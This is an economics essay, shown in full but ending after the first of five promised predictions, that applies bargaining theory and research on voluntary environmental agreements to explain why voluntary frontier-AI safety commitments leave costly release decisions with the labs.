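# Where voluntary AI safety agreements settle when labs hold the best outside options

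## How bargaining models predict what an agreement will say

A voluntary AI safety agreement is a published promise by companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models to do safety work that no law yet requires. The promise is usually made to a government, and it may cover testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model files from theft, reporting accidents, or giving outside evaluators access. These companies, or labs, have signed a series of such agreements since 2023, from the commitments the White House announced in July of that year to a declaration in Paris in November 2026.

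Most voluntary agreements make firm commitments where these cost a lab little, such as testing its models, publishing a safety policy and talking to officials. The wording is looser where a promise could cost real money, including on how dangerous a model has to be before the lab holds it back, who judges that, and what follows if the lab goes ahead anyway. Those decisions tend to stay with the lab. Bargaining theory offers an explanation for this pattern that doesn't depend on bad faith or on the lack of a settled measure of how dangerous a model is.

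Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who can gain by cooperating but want different terms. John Nash, who founded the modern version in 1950, described two individuals with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), who quote this phrase in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, write that the theory aims to predict which deal the parties will reach and has little bearing on which deal would be just or best for society. In Nash's theory, the terms depend heavily on the parties' disagreement payoffs, which are what each gets if they reach no agreement.

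### What each side has without a deal

When talks with a government fail, a lab goes on training and selling models. The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give an idea of what that is worth, because the company disclosed them for its stock-market listing in November 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months, also about $1.3 billion a week. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that growth had slowed and the lab had returned to an operating loss.

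A lab in that position has strong reasons to resist any safeguard that delays its sales. Halting all sales for a month would cost Anthropic more than $5 billion in revenue while its expenses continued. Delaying one new model would cost less because the older models stay on sale, though how much less depends on how fast customers leave for a rival. Declining to sign a safety agreement would not directly cost a lab any of this revenue.

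The lab can also spend money to get the rules it prefers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own models, spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Labs can also spend on elections. Super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on US campaigns, spent money on the 2026 midterms to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Their backers include OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). These sums are small for the companies, since the $3.17 million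 from OpenAI and Anthropic equals about 25 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter.

The threat to move to a friendlier country is weaker than it looks, because a lab can move its staff and model files but not its data centres. A lab that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing would have to leave much of that capacity behind or run it from abroad under the old government's oversight.

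The government has worse alternatives to an agreement than the labs do. It can ask its legislature for a law, but that may take years and may fail, and in the meantime labs release models with whatever precautions each thinks sufficient. Its officials usually know less about the models than the labs do, so they would need the labs' help even to write a strict rule well. The government also wants the models for its armed forces and offices, and for the economic growth it hopes they will bring, so it has reason to avoid a long dispute with the labs. A government with its own testing staff and enough purchasing power to get access to models on ordinary commercial terms loses less when talks collapse than a small country that depends on a lab's goodwill.

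Labs also differ in how much they would lose without an agreement, and for some the loss may not be small. A lab with large public contracts could lose them, and one that sells mainly to consumers has to worry about public anger after an accident. Lawsuits are a risk too. Technology companies had just lost major cases when Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million of lobbying between January and March by eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. Meta, with its advertising income, could probably withstand a long fight over AI rules more easily than Anthropic, which has $70 billion of computing to pay for.

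Legal or public risk changes the terms of a deal only if signing changes the risk. Suppose lawsuits reduce a lab's payoff by 10 points whether or not it signs. Its gain from agreeing stays the same, because its payoffs with and without a deal fall equally. A contract available only to signatories can change the terms, because the lab loses it by refusing to sign. Much of the risk labs face from courts and the public remains after they sign.

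The labs' lobbying suggests that they see some danger in having no deal. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, linked the jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. A lab that was sure no law was coming would have less reason to spend. The inference is tentative because companies lobby on many subjects, including antitrust.

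### The Nash solution

Nash asked where two rational parties of equal skill would settle, given what each could get by failing to agree. Binmore and colleagues describe his answer as the leading solution concept for bargaining. Write u₁ and u₂ for what the two parties get from a possible deal, and q₁ and q₂ for their disagreement payoffs. The pair (q₁, q₂) is the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the feasible deal that makes this product as large as possible:

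(u₁ − q₁) × (u₂ − q₂)

Each bracket is one party's gain over having no deal. The product is larger when the gains are balanced, because a deal that gives one party nearly all the gain makes the other party's bracket nearly zero.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions, which Rasmusen (2020) sets out in plain words in *Back to Bargaining Basics*. No other possible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The result stays the same when one swaps the labels "party 1" and "party 2", changes the units for measuring the parties' satisfaction, or removes possible deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway.

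Take a gain worth 100 points, with x points going to the lab and 100 − x to the government, and assume that each side values points at face value. Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

x = q₁ + ½ × (100 − q₁ − q₂)

Under the split-the-difference rule, the lab gets its disagreement payoff (what it would get without a deal) plus half of what is left after both sides have received theirs. Suppose the total is 100. If the lab's disagreement payoff is 30 and the government's is 0, the lab gets 30 + 35 = 65. If the government's is 20, the lab gets 30 + 25 = 55. A government can therefore get better terms by improving its own position without a deal, even if the lab's stays the same.

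Equal skill is a strong assumption, and economists relax it by adding exponents, which stand for bargaining power:

(u₁ − q₁)^α × (u₂ − q₂)^(1 − α)

The lab's share then becomes q₁ + α × (100 − q₁ − q₂). With α = 0.6 and disagreement payoffs of q₁ = 30 and q₂ = 0, it is 72. The exponent α could easily be adjusted to cover whatever the theory fails to explain, so it helps to know what determines it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed an explanation in 1982 by modelling the bargaining process.

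In Rubinstein's model the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal delays agreement by one round. A sum received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same sum now. The party making the offer gets a share u. The other party could refuse, make the next offer itself and get u one round later, which is worth δu today. The opening offer therefore has to leave it δu, so 1 − u = δu and u = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the party that opens gets 52.6 per cent and the other gets 47.4. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50–50. If one party is more patient, it gets a larger share. With short rounds, the lab's share is the government's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates, so a lab that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year against a government's 10 per cent gets two thirds.

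In a harsher variant, each party loses a fixed amount per round. The party that loses less, even by a tiny margin, takes the whole gain if it makes the opening offer and nearly all of it if the other side does. Real talks are unlikely to end this way, but the result still suggests that delay may favor a lab. A lab that sells its models throughout the talks may lose almost nothing by waiting, while the government sees new models come out before it has an agreement.

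Rasmusen derives the equal split from a different model. Each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises its share but also the chance that the talks collapse. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse, so it has less reason to be tough, and in equilibrium the shares are equal. In that model, both parties get a payoff of zero if the talks collapse. If one party instead had a high payoff after a collapse, by the same reasoning it would lose less by being tough.

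The results above are for two parties, and Rubinstein's does not hold with three. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns making offers and any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least one half. Players keep to a division because they expect that anyone who asks for more will trigger a switch to a worse one. A government that negotiates with several labs together is closer to this case, so the two-party formulas apply best when the labs act as a bloc or negotiate with the government one at a time.

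### Status-quo payoffs and outside options

The formulas don't specify which number to use for q. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) addresses this question with two versions of the alternating-offers model. In one, the parties want to settle because they lose by waiting. In the other, they want to settle because each refusal risks ending the talks for good. As the loss from waiting or the risk of breakdown shrinks towards zero, the outcome in both versions approaches the Nash solution, but only if one chooses the proper disagreement point for each.

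The later survey explains what "proper" means. When time pressure leads the parties to settle, the disagreement payoff is what each party receives while the talks continue without result, also called its status-quo payoff. The standard example is a wage strike, in which the disagreement payoff is what the workers and the company live on while the strike lasts. When the risk of breakdown leads them to settle, it is what each would have after the breakdown. An outside option, meaning what a party gets by ending the talks for good and doing something else, should not be used as the disagreement payoff in either case.

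Under the deal-me-out rule, an outside option changes the deal only if it is better than what the party would get without it. Suppose a lab can expect 50 points by staying at the table and 30 by leaving. The government can ignore a threat to leave, because the lab would lose 20 points by carrying it out. If leaving is instead worth 70, the threat is credible, and the government has to offer 70 to keep the lab at the table. It need not offer more, because the lab could not do better by leaving.

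In the exact version of the model, the option starts to matter at δ/(1 + δ) for the party that responds to the opening offer, or 47.4 points when δ is 0.9. The result also depends on when a party can leave. It holds for face-to-face talks in which a party must hear an offer before walking out, which always gives the other side one more chance to save the deal. Shaked found that if a party can walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, a final offer is believable in some equilibria but not in others. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached very different conclusions about outside options, and the survey calls for more research on the question.

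For a pie of 100 and a government that gets nothing without a deal, the two rules give a lab these shares.

| Lab's outside option d | Split-the-difference: 50 + d/2 | Deal-me-out: the larger of 50 and d |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 |

The difference between the two rules matters most to a government that wants to make refusal less attractive. If it cuts d from 40 to 20, perhaps by reserving some public contracts for signatories, the lab's share falls from 70 to 60 under split-the-difference but stays at 50 under deal-me-out. The comparison reverses when the lab has a strong outside option. Cutting d from 70 to 50 lowers the lab's share by 10 points under split-the-difference and by 20 under deal-me-out, where the share now falls one point for each point cut from d.

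Which rule fits an AI lab depends on its fallback. The $1.3 billion a week from ordinary business keeps arriving during the talks, so it is a status-quo payoff, and status-quo payoffs affect the deal whatever their size. The lab could also leave the talks and earn the same income, but leaving would not improve its terms. If going on as before is worth 70 to the lab, the split-the-difference rule already gives it 85 in a deal. Relocating, or campaigning for a weak federal law instead of an agreement, is closer to a true outside option, which a government can disregard unless it is worth more to the lab than the deal on offer.

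For labs, split-the-difference looks like the better first guess, and under it mild pressure could have some effect. But the pressure has to change what the lab receives while no agreement exists. Threatening to make relocation expensive would not help a government if the lab was never going to relocate.

The two kinds of payoff can also combine. An outside event might end the talks, such as an election, a bad accident, or a law passed by an impatient legislature. Let λ be the yearly rate at which such an event might occur, ρ a party's yearly discount rate, and b what the party gets after the event. If the party receives nothing during the talks, Binmore and colleagues put its disagreement payoff at λb/(λ + ρ). With λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and b = 30, that is 20. For a lab whose income during endless talks would be worth 70, the same reasoning gives (70ρ + λb)/(λ + ρ), or about 43.

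Bargaining models predict how the gains from an agreement are divided, which depends on the agreement's wording. A lab's share grows when the text lets it set its own thresholds, check its own compliance or withdraw without penalty. Clauses that give outsiders a say over a release reduce the lab's share most, so they are the first to be dropped when its payoff without a deal is high. The government keeps terms that burden the lab little but are still useful to officials, such as information sharing, regular meetings and a public promise to test. Both sides sign because each gains a little compared with no deal. If this explanation is right, commitments should become stricter when the outcome without a deal gets worse for labs or better for governments, and should change little when officials merely argue harder.

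### How people bargain in experiments

Economists long treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) thought this naive and, in *An outside option experiment*, tested it with real bargainers against a strategic analysis, which predicted that an outside option would have no effect on the deal "unless a bargainer would then go elsewhere". This prediction, known as deal-me-out, performed well compared with the conventional one. The result is evidence for deal-me-out where the fallback is an option that a bargainer can leave the negotiation to take.

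In a later experiment, reported in *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016), 308 students at the University of Arizona played a game for money, once each, in anonymous pairs. Player A could stay out or go in. Staying out gave A $10 and player B nothing in one version of the game, and gave each player $5 in the other. If A went in, B decided how to divide $30 between them. Beforehand, the players could send each other proposals for as long as they liked, and either could break off the talks. Some pairs made binding deals, which the software carried out, while others made informal deals, which B could ignore once A had gone in.

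In the game where A had $10 to fall back on and B had nothing, split-the-difference predicts that a binding deal will give A $10 plus half of the remaining $20, leaving B with $10. Deal-me-out predicts that B will keep $15, because A's $10 is less than half of the $30 pie and so does not affect the split.

| Type of deal | Payoffs if A stays out (A, B) | Split-the-difference: B keeps | Deal-me-out: B keeps | Deals with B below $15 | Deals with B at $15 | Deals with B above $15 |
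|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | $10, $0 | $10 | $15 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Binding | $5, $5 | $15 | $15 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Informal | $10, $0 | $10 | $15 | 3 | 21 | 0 |
| Informal | $5, $5 | $15 | $15 | 0 | 18 | 8 |

In the case where the models' predictions differ, 22 of the 24 pairs agreed on $15 each, as deal-me-out predicts. But as Dufwenberg and colleagues point out, pairs might also choose an equal split because it is fair or because it is the obvious number. A fallback worth more than half of the total would be a harder test, since an equal split would then leave one party worse off than having no deal.

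In Anbarci and Feltovich's *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs instead of receiving them by chance, and about a quarter of the time one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half of the pie. Subjects still gained less from a strong position than theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich had measured this tendency earlier, in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013). Subjects in that experiment met changing opponents, and both sides could see the randomly drawn disagreement payoffs. They responded about half as much as predicted to changes in their own disagreement payoff and in their opponent's. At that rate, cutting a lab's disagreement payoff from 40 to 20 in the pie example would move the deal by about 5 points instead of 10.

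A good outside option can also prevent a deal. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995) had one player claim a share of a cake while the other simultaneously made a claim or opted out for a fixed payment. If the second player opted out, the first got nothing. If the claims added up to less than the cake, each player received their claim plus half of the remainder, and if they added up to more, both got nothing. Theories that assume efficiency predict that the second player will stay in. Subjects commonly did when the payment was small, but they often opted out when it was larger. Binmore and colleagues think that people learn by trial and error to claim large shares faster than they learn to keep the other player from opting out. Governments are in the first player's position when they ask a lab for strict terms, and a lab with a good outside option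 may decline to take part.

The factor of one half probably understates how hard labs bargain. Labs hire professional negotiators and bargain over enormous sums, while the students played for $30. A board might also be much more willing than an undergraduate to use a strong position.

### Agreements that nothing enforces

Nash and his successors mostly assumed that a deal binds both sides, but voluntary commitments are seldom binding. In a model where everyone cares only about money, a promise that nobody enforces should be worthless. The informal pairs in the Arizona experiment, whose promises were also unenforced, are the closest to voluntary safety agreements. Like a lab, player B moves last and decides how much to keep after the other side has relied on the promise.

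Most players honored their informal agreements. All 51 informal pairs reached one. In the game with payoffs of $10 and nothing, 1 of 24 A-players stayed out after making an informal agreement, compared with 9 of 26 in a control group that could not talk. Among the 49 B-players whose partner had agreed to go in and did so, 33 kept exactly the sum they had promised to keep. Two kept less and 14 kept more, including five who took the whole $30.

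Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the pattern by the pain of breaking one's word and the effort of keeping it when money is within reach. For an honest person, the pain is enough to prevent a breach. The effort of resisting temptation still makes an informal deal less attractive than a binding deal on the same terms, so the party that faces the temptation may need compensation before it agrees.

Suppose that resisting temptation costs B 80 cents for every extra dollar B could grab. With an equal split, B gets $15 and could grab another $15, so resisting costs $12 and the deal is worth only $3 to B. B accepts that deal if its fallback is nothing, but not if its fallback is $5. With the $5 fallback, B has to keep a little over $16 before signing makes sense.

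The informal deals moved in that direction. In the game with payoffs of $5 each, 8 of 26 gave B more than $15. In the game with $10 for A and nothing for B, none of 24 did. A difference of that size between the two sets of deals would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The experiment found no significant difference between the two binding treatments. A's fallback changed along with B's, so the difference in informal deals can't be attributed to B's fallback alone. Still, a fallback far below half of the pie, which should have no effect under deal-me-out, seems to have mattered once the deal rested on B's word alone. This is discouraging for a government whose only instrument is a voluntary text, because a lab's modest alternatives can push the terms in its favour even when they would be irrelevant to a binding contract.

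In three informal deals, B agreed to keep less than half the money, including one in which B agreed to keep nothing. All three B-players broke the deal, keeping $15, $18 and $20. Three cases are little evidence, but they are consistent with the suspicion that a weak party can sometimes persuade a strong one to promise more than it will deliver.

It is hard to judge how closely a company resembles player B. A company feels no shame about breaking a promise, though its staff may, and the executive who signed the agreement may have left by the time it restricts what the company wants to do. Much of the remaining deterrent is how customers, employees and officials would respond. Each new model also gives a lab a fresh temptation to break its agreement, and the amount it could gain grows with its sales, whereas the students were tempted once, a few minutes after agreeing, by a fixed amount.

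## Voluntary agreements made under the threat of a law

Economists have studied unenforced promises by companies most closely in pollution control. In 1995 Germany's major industry associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from the 1990 level by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) compares this deal with others in the Netherlands, France and the United States.

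A polluting firm facing the threat of a law is in much the same position as an AI lab, except that officials can measure emissions more easily than how dangerous a model is.

### Signing to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, asked when a regulator and a single polluting firm will reach a voluntary agreement. They assume that if the two sides fail to agree, a law follows with a given probability p. The firm will accept any agreement that costs less than the expected cost of the law. If the law would cost it $10 million and has an even chance of passing, the firm will accept any agreement that costs less than $5 million. The regulator will accept any agreement that does more good than it can expect from the chance of a law.

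With one firm, some agreement always makes both sides better off. It can be cheaper than a law because the firm can choose how to cut pollution, and it can also save administrative costs. The agreed cut generally gets larger as p rises. If p is high enough, the two sides may settle on the cut that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

Both sides would accept a range of levels, so the result also depends on bargaining power. Schmelzer (1997), in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, is more pessimistic than Segerson and Miceli. Schmelzer finds that when the parties can choose from a continuous range of emission levels, the level they agree on is always higher than the efficient one, including under the Nash solution. The state does better if it is patient, if bargaining costs little, and if the talks are likely to break down.

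Research on real firms gives some support to the idea that a voluntary scheme needs a law behind it. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) reviews the field and concludes that mandatory regulation typically strongly improves firms' environmental performance, and that voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to achieve much. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat.

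A stronger threat doesn't always produce more voluntary action. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) describes an industry that can cut pollution voluntarily to keep a campaign group from pushing for a law. The group has to pay a fixed cost to start its campaign, and the law then passes with some probability. When that probability is low, the industry makes a small cut, which is enough to make the campaign not worth its cost. When the probability is high, the industry makes a large cut, because otherwise it would almost certainly face the law. In between, it makes no cut and risks the law.

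Suppose the law would require a cut of 0.5 and starting a campaign costs the group 0.05. By Lyon and Maxwell's formulas, the industry then cuts 0.17 if the law has a 15 per cent chance of passing, nothing if it has a 50 per cent chance, and 0.44 if it has a 90 per cent chance.

This result applies better to labs' unilateral pledges than to negotiated agreements. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, nobody negotiates with the industry, so a voluntary cut helps the industry only if it is large enough to stop the campaign. A government that negotiates can offer to drop the law in exchange for an agreed level, and a lab will accept a higher level as the law becomes more likely.

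### Several firms at the table

A government rarely negotiates with one lab alone. *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2003) models a regulator negotiating with several firms that differ in how strongly they oppose environmental control. Its main result is the toughest-firm principle, which holds that the firm with the most aggressive attitude essentially determines the outcome. This is easiest to see when an agreement needs every firm's consent, because the regulator can't ask for more than the most reluctant firm will accept. The other firms have little reason to complain, since a weak agreement costs them less too.

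Manzini and Mariotti assume that the regulator dislikes having to legislate and that some agreement will emerge. Their model therefore explains how strict an agreement will be, but not why talks sometimes fail. In *On Coordination of Abatement*, de Vries (2011) points out that earlier authors either assumed that firms have no difficulty dividing the work among themselves or treated the division as already settled. This omission matters less for AI, where a commitment text usually asks every lab to take the same measures.

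Firms can also stay out of an agreement and let other firms meet its target. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies a regulator that threatens a whole industry with a tax unless the industry meets a joint target. Its simplest example has two identical firms, each earning 100 − (10 − e)² dollars when it emits e units. With no policy, each emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will otherwise impose a tax of $4 a unit, which would lead each firm to emit 8 units and leave it with $64.

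If both firms join the voluntary scheme, each emits 8 units and pays no tax. If only one joins, it must cut its emissions to 6 units to meet the target alone. The table lists firm 1's earnings first, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If firm 2 joins, firm 1 earns more by staying out. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 earns more by joining, because it would earn $84 instead of the $64 it would earn under the tax. In equilibrium, one firm joins and the other free rides.

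Dawson and Segerson prove a similar result for any number of identical firms. The only group that can meet the target and hold together is the smallest one for which membership is profitable. If a member of that group left, the scheme would collapse and the tax would follow. A larger group would lose members, because one could leave without triggering the tax. The industry still meets the target, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, because only a few firms do the work of meeting it. In the two-firm example, total earnings before tax are $184 under the voluntary scheme and $192 under the tax.

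If the target is strict enough, nobody may join. With a target of 12 units, a lone member would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so both firms staying out is also an equilibrium. If the regulator threatened an equally strict limit on each firm instead of a tax, only a scheme that every firm joined could meet the target, and the industry would gain nothing by meeting it voluntarily.

The assumption that only the total matters applies least well to AI. One firm's extra emissions cuts make up for another's emissions, but extra testing at one lab does not make a rival's untested model safer. An agreement that leaves out one careless lab may therefore fail to prevent a law, since a single serious accident could be enough to prompt one. Other labs would then have less reason to sign.

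### Lobbying and the threat of a law

The chance of a law depends partly on lobbying by the companies that would have to obey it. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) includes this lobbying in a model with a regulator, a polluting firm and a legislature. If the regulator and the firm fail to reach a voluntary agreement, the regulator asks the legislature for a law, and the firm offers campaign contributions to the legislator who decides how strict it will be. The legislator gives weight v to public welfare and 1 − v to contributions.

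Glachant assumes that the firm's costs rise with the square of the amount of pollution it has to cut. The law then requires a fraction v of the socially best cut. Under the law, the firm would pay for lobbying contributions as well as compliance, so to avoid both it would agree to as much as √v of the best cut. If v is 0.5, the law requires 50 per cent of the best cut, and the firm would agree to as much as 71 per cent. So if agreements were binding, there would always be one stricter than the law, though still short of the best cut. The firm would cut more pollution to save on lobbying, and the regulator would avoid a law weakened by lobbying.

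Most real agreements are not binding, and in Glachant's model the regulator can punish a breach only by going back to the legislature. That takes time, so the firm discounts the cost of the punishment by a factor δ between 0 and 1. It keeps its promise only if keeping it costs less than the discounted cost of the later law and the lobbying. With the same cost function, the firm will honor a level of at most √(δv). If v and δ are both 0.5, that is 50 per cent of the best level, which is no better than the law. If δ falls to 0.3, it is only 39 per cent. A voluntary agreement is better than the law in this example only if δ is greater than v, meaning that the firm cares about later punishment and the legislature is easy to influence.

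Glachant also shows that the firm would sign any agreement, however strict. A low target costs it less than the law would, and if the target is high, it can sign, break the agreement and face the law later than it would have otherwise. A company's signature on a strict agreement is therefore weak evidence that it means to comply. In the full model, the regulator doesn't know how patient the firm is. The regulator can choose a target low enough that even an impatient firm would comply, or a higher one with some risk of breach.

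Lobbying has two opposite effects on the usefulness of an agreement. It makes the law worse, which makes it easier for an agreement to improve on the law, but it also makes the law a weaker threat. Glachant finds that the advantage of an agreement is greatest when the legislature is moderately open to lobbying. An AI lab that spends money to weaken a bill may therefore also weaken the promises it makes to avoid the bill.

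In the 2004 model the polluter is the only lobby. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) adds an environmental lobby, and the contest between the two determines how likely the law is. An agreement still always emerges and is more efficient than the law. Both models assume the regulator wants what is best for society. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997) does not make this assumption and warns that some voluntary agreements may raise compliance costs and reduce social welfare. A politically biased regulator and a polluter can reach a deal that suits them both at the public's expense. A government that wants a lab's models for its armed forces may not be neutral either.

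Political institutions also affect how seriously a company takes the threat. Delmas and Terlaak found no agreement in the United States that explicitly replaced regulation for an entire industry, while the Netherlands had more than 100 negotiated agreements of various kinds. They attribute such differences largely to how countries divide political power. A US regulator that threatens a law may lack the support of Congress. If it promises that no law will follow, Congress, a state or a court may override the promise. A company then has less to fear from refusing to sign and less to gain from signing.

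### Self-regulation before the talks

Companies often adopt their own safeguards before negotiations begin. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, asked whether this helps or hinders a later agreement. In their model, the firm first decides how much pollution to cut on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement, and turns to the legislature only if the talks fail. The more effort the regulator puts into gathering evidence and persuading legislators, the more likely a law is to pass.

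If the firm has already cut some pollution, the law would achieve less, so the regulator has less reason to push for it. The law becomes less likely, and the firm can insist on a weaker agreement. The drawback for the firm is that it has to carry out its own cuts even if no law ever passes.

Made-up figures that fit the model's assumptions illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a level q costs the firm 0.12q² and is worth q − q²/20 to society, so the best level is 10. Giving the law a chance p of passing costs the regulator 5p² in effort. Without self-regulation, the regulator would aim for a 50 per cent chance, the firm would agree to any level up to 7.1, and the regulator would accept any level above 1.3. If the firm first adopts a level of 2 on its own, at a cost of 0.48, the regulator would aim for only a 32 per cent chance. The firm's upper limit falls to 5.9, and the regulator's lower limit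 rises to 2.7 because it now gets something even if the law fails.

Whether the firm gains by self-regulating before the talks depends on the regulator's bargaining power. If the regulator is strong, the agreement ends up near the firm's upper limit, so the firm gains by self-regulating to lower that limit. If the regulator is weak, the agreement ends up near the regulator's lower limit, which self-regulation raises, so the firm does better to wait. Fleckinger and Glachant find that a firm facing a regulator that can negotiate agreements will self-regulate only if the regulator's bargaining power is above some threshold. When it does, society is worse off than if the firm had waited.

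The result reverses if the regulator can't negotiate agreements and has to rely on legislation. Self-regulation then always occurs and benefits society, since it leaves some protection in place if the law fails. A weak regulator would do better if it couldn't make voluntary agreements, while a strong one would do worse.

The finding holds when the firm can lobby and when there are several firms. It fails if the regulator can influence only how strict the law is and not whether it passes, and self-regulation then has no effect on social welfare. For AI, influence over whether a law passes probably matters more, because bills often fail before anyone settles their details. A lab that publishes its own safety policy may reduce officials' interest in legislation even if the policy is modest. The model doesn't cover other effects of a published policy, such as giving legislators a standard to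 copy into law.

### An illustrative model for AI labs

The main ideas in these papers fit into a small model with numbers. The numbers are illustrative and not estimates of anything.

Let s be the safeguard level, on a scale from 0 to 10. An agreement at level s lowers a lab's payoff by s points and raises the government's by s points. Signing also gives the lab a benefit w, such as a better reputation or access to officials. If the talks fail, a law at level 10 passes with probability p. The law would lower the lab's payoff by 12 points instead of 10, because the lab would have less freedom to choose how it complies.

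Without a deal, the government can expect 10p points, so it will accept an agreement only if s is at least 10p. The lab can expect to lose 12p points. If it signs, it loses s and gains w, so it will accept any s up to 12p + w. If the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally, they settle halfway between these limits:

s = 11p + w/2

With p = 0.5 and w = 1, the government needs at least 5, the lab will accept up to 7, and they agree on 6. The level would be 5 if the lab had all the bargaining power and 7 if the government did. Changing p has a larger effect than changing bargaining power, as the table shows for a lab with w = 1.

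| Probability of a law (p) | Government's minimum | Lab's maximum | Signed level, even split | Signed level, deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8 |

The last column applies the deal-me-out rule. While the talks continue, there are no safeguards and no signing benefit. Compared with that, the only joint gain from an agreement is the lab's w of 1 point. An equal split would give each side half a point, but the government can leave and ask for a law, which is worth 5 points to it when p is 0.5. The lab has to match those 5 points but need not offer more.

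The right column depends on how the law would come about. If the government has to break off the talks to seek a law, the law is an outside option and deal-me-out applies. If the legislature might pass a law on its own while the talks go on, the law is a risk of breakdown and the even split is the better guess. *The Impact of Voluntary Environmental Agreements on Firmns’ Incentives for Technology Adoption* (Lehmann 2000) instead gives the outside option to industry, which can fight planned regulation politically. In either column, the level rises steeply with p.

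Signing is only the beginning, since a lab decides again later whether to comply. By then it has already enjoyed most of w. If it breaks the agreement, it suffers an exit cost e, such as lost contracts or bad publicity, and a law follows with probability p′. The lab keeps its promise only while

s ≤ e + 12p′

If public attention has moved on and p′ is 0.05, with e = 1, the lab will honor safeguards only up to 1.6, although it signed at 6. It would keep the whole agreement only if p′ were at least 0.42.

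A lab that foresees this has good reason to sign. If it signs at 6 and complies, it loses 5 points. If it refuses, it expects to lose 6. If it signs and then breaks the agreement, it loses only 0.6. The government, which could have expected 5 points from seeking a law at once, gets 0.5. This is Glachant's delaying strategy, and the government can avoid it only by insisting on terms that the lab will still want to honor later.

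Under the toughest-firm principle, the most reluctant lab limits what all the labs can agree to. For example, when a law is unlikely (p = 0.05), the threat of it adds 0.6 points to the safeguard level each of three labs will accept. The first lab sells mainly to cautious businesses and gains a lot from a reputation for safety, so its w is 3. The second lab's w is 1 and the third's is 0.2. The highest levels they will accept are therefore 3.6, 1.6 and 0.8. If all three have to sign the same text, its safeguard level can't be higher than 0.8. The first two could agree to 1.6 without the third, but the third would then have no commitments.

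Free-riding would lower these limits, each of which includes the 0.6 points that a lab saves by avoiding the threat. If each lab expects the chance of a law to stay the same whether or not it signs, it will give up only as much as the signing benefit is worth, and the limits fall to 3, 1 and 0.2. The government needs at least 0.5, so the limit of 0.2 rules out a unanimous agreement.

The model reduces a text with many clauses to a single number and keeps p the same whatever the lab does, although Glachant, alone and with Fleckinger, gives good reasons to think that labs can lower p. It also assumes that the government knows what each lab would accept. Labs usually know more about their own costs than officials do, so they can probably get away with overstating them.

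### Five predictions

1. Commitment texts are stronger where a law is likelier. In the model, the signed level rises by 1.1 points for every 10 percentage points added to p. Real texts may respond less, since the subjects in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment reacted about half as strongly as theory predicts. A strict text from a country where nobody expected a law would count against this prediction, unless the signing benefit was unusually large.

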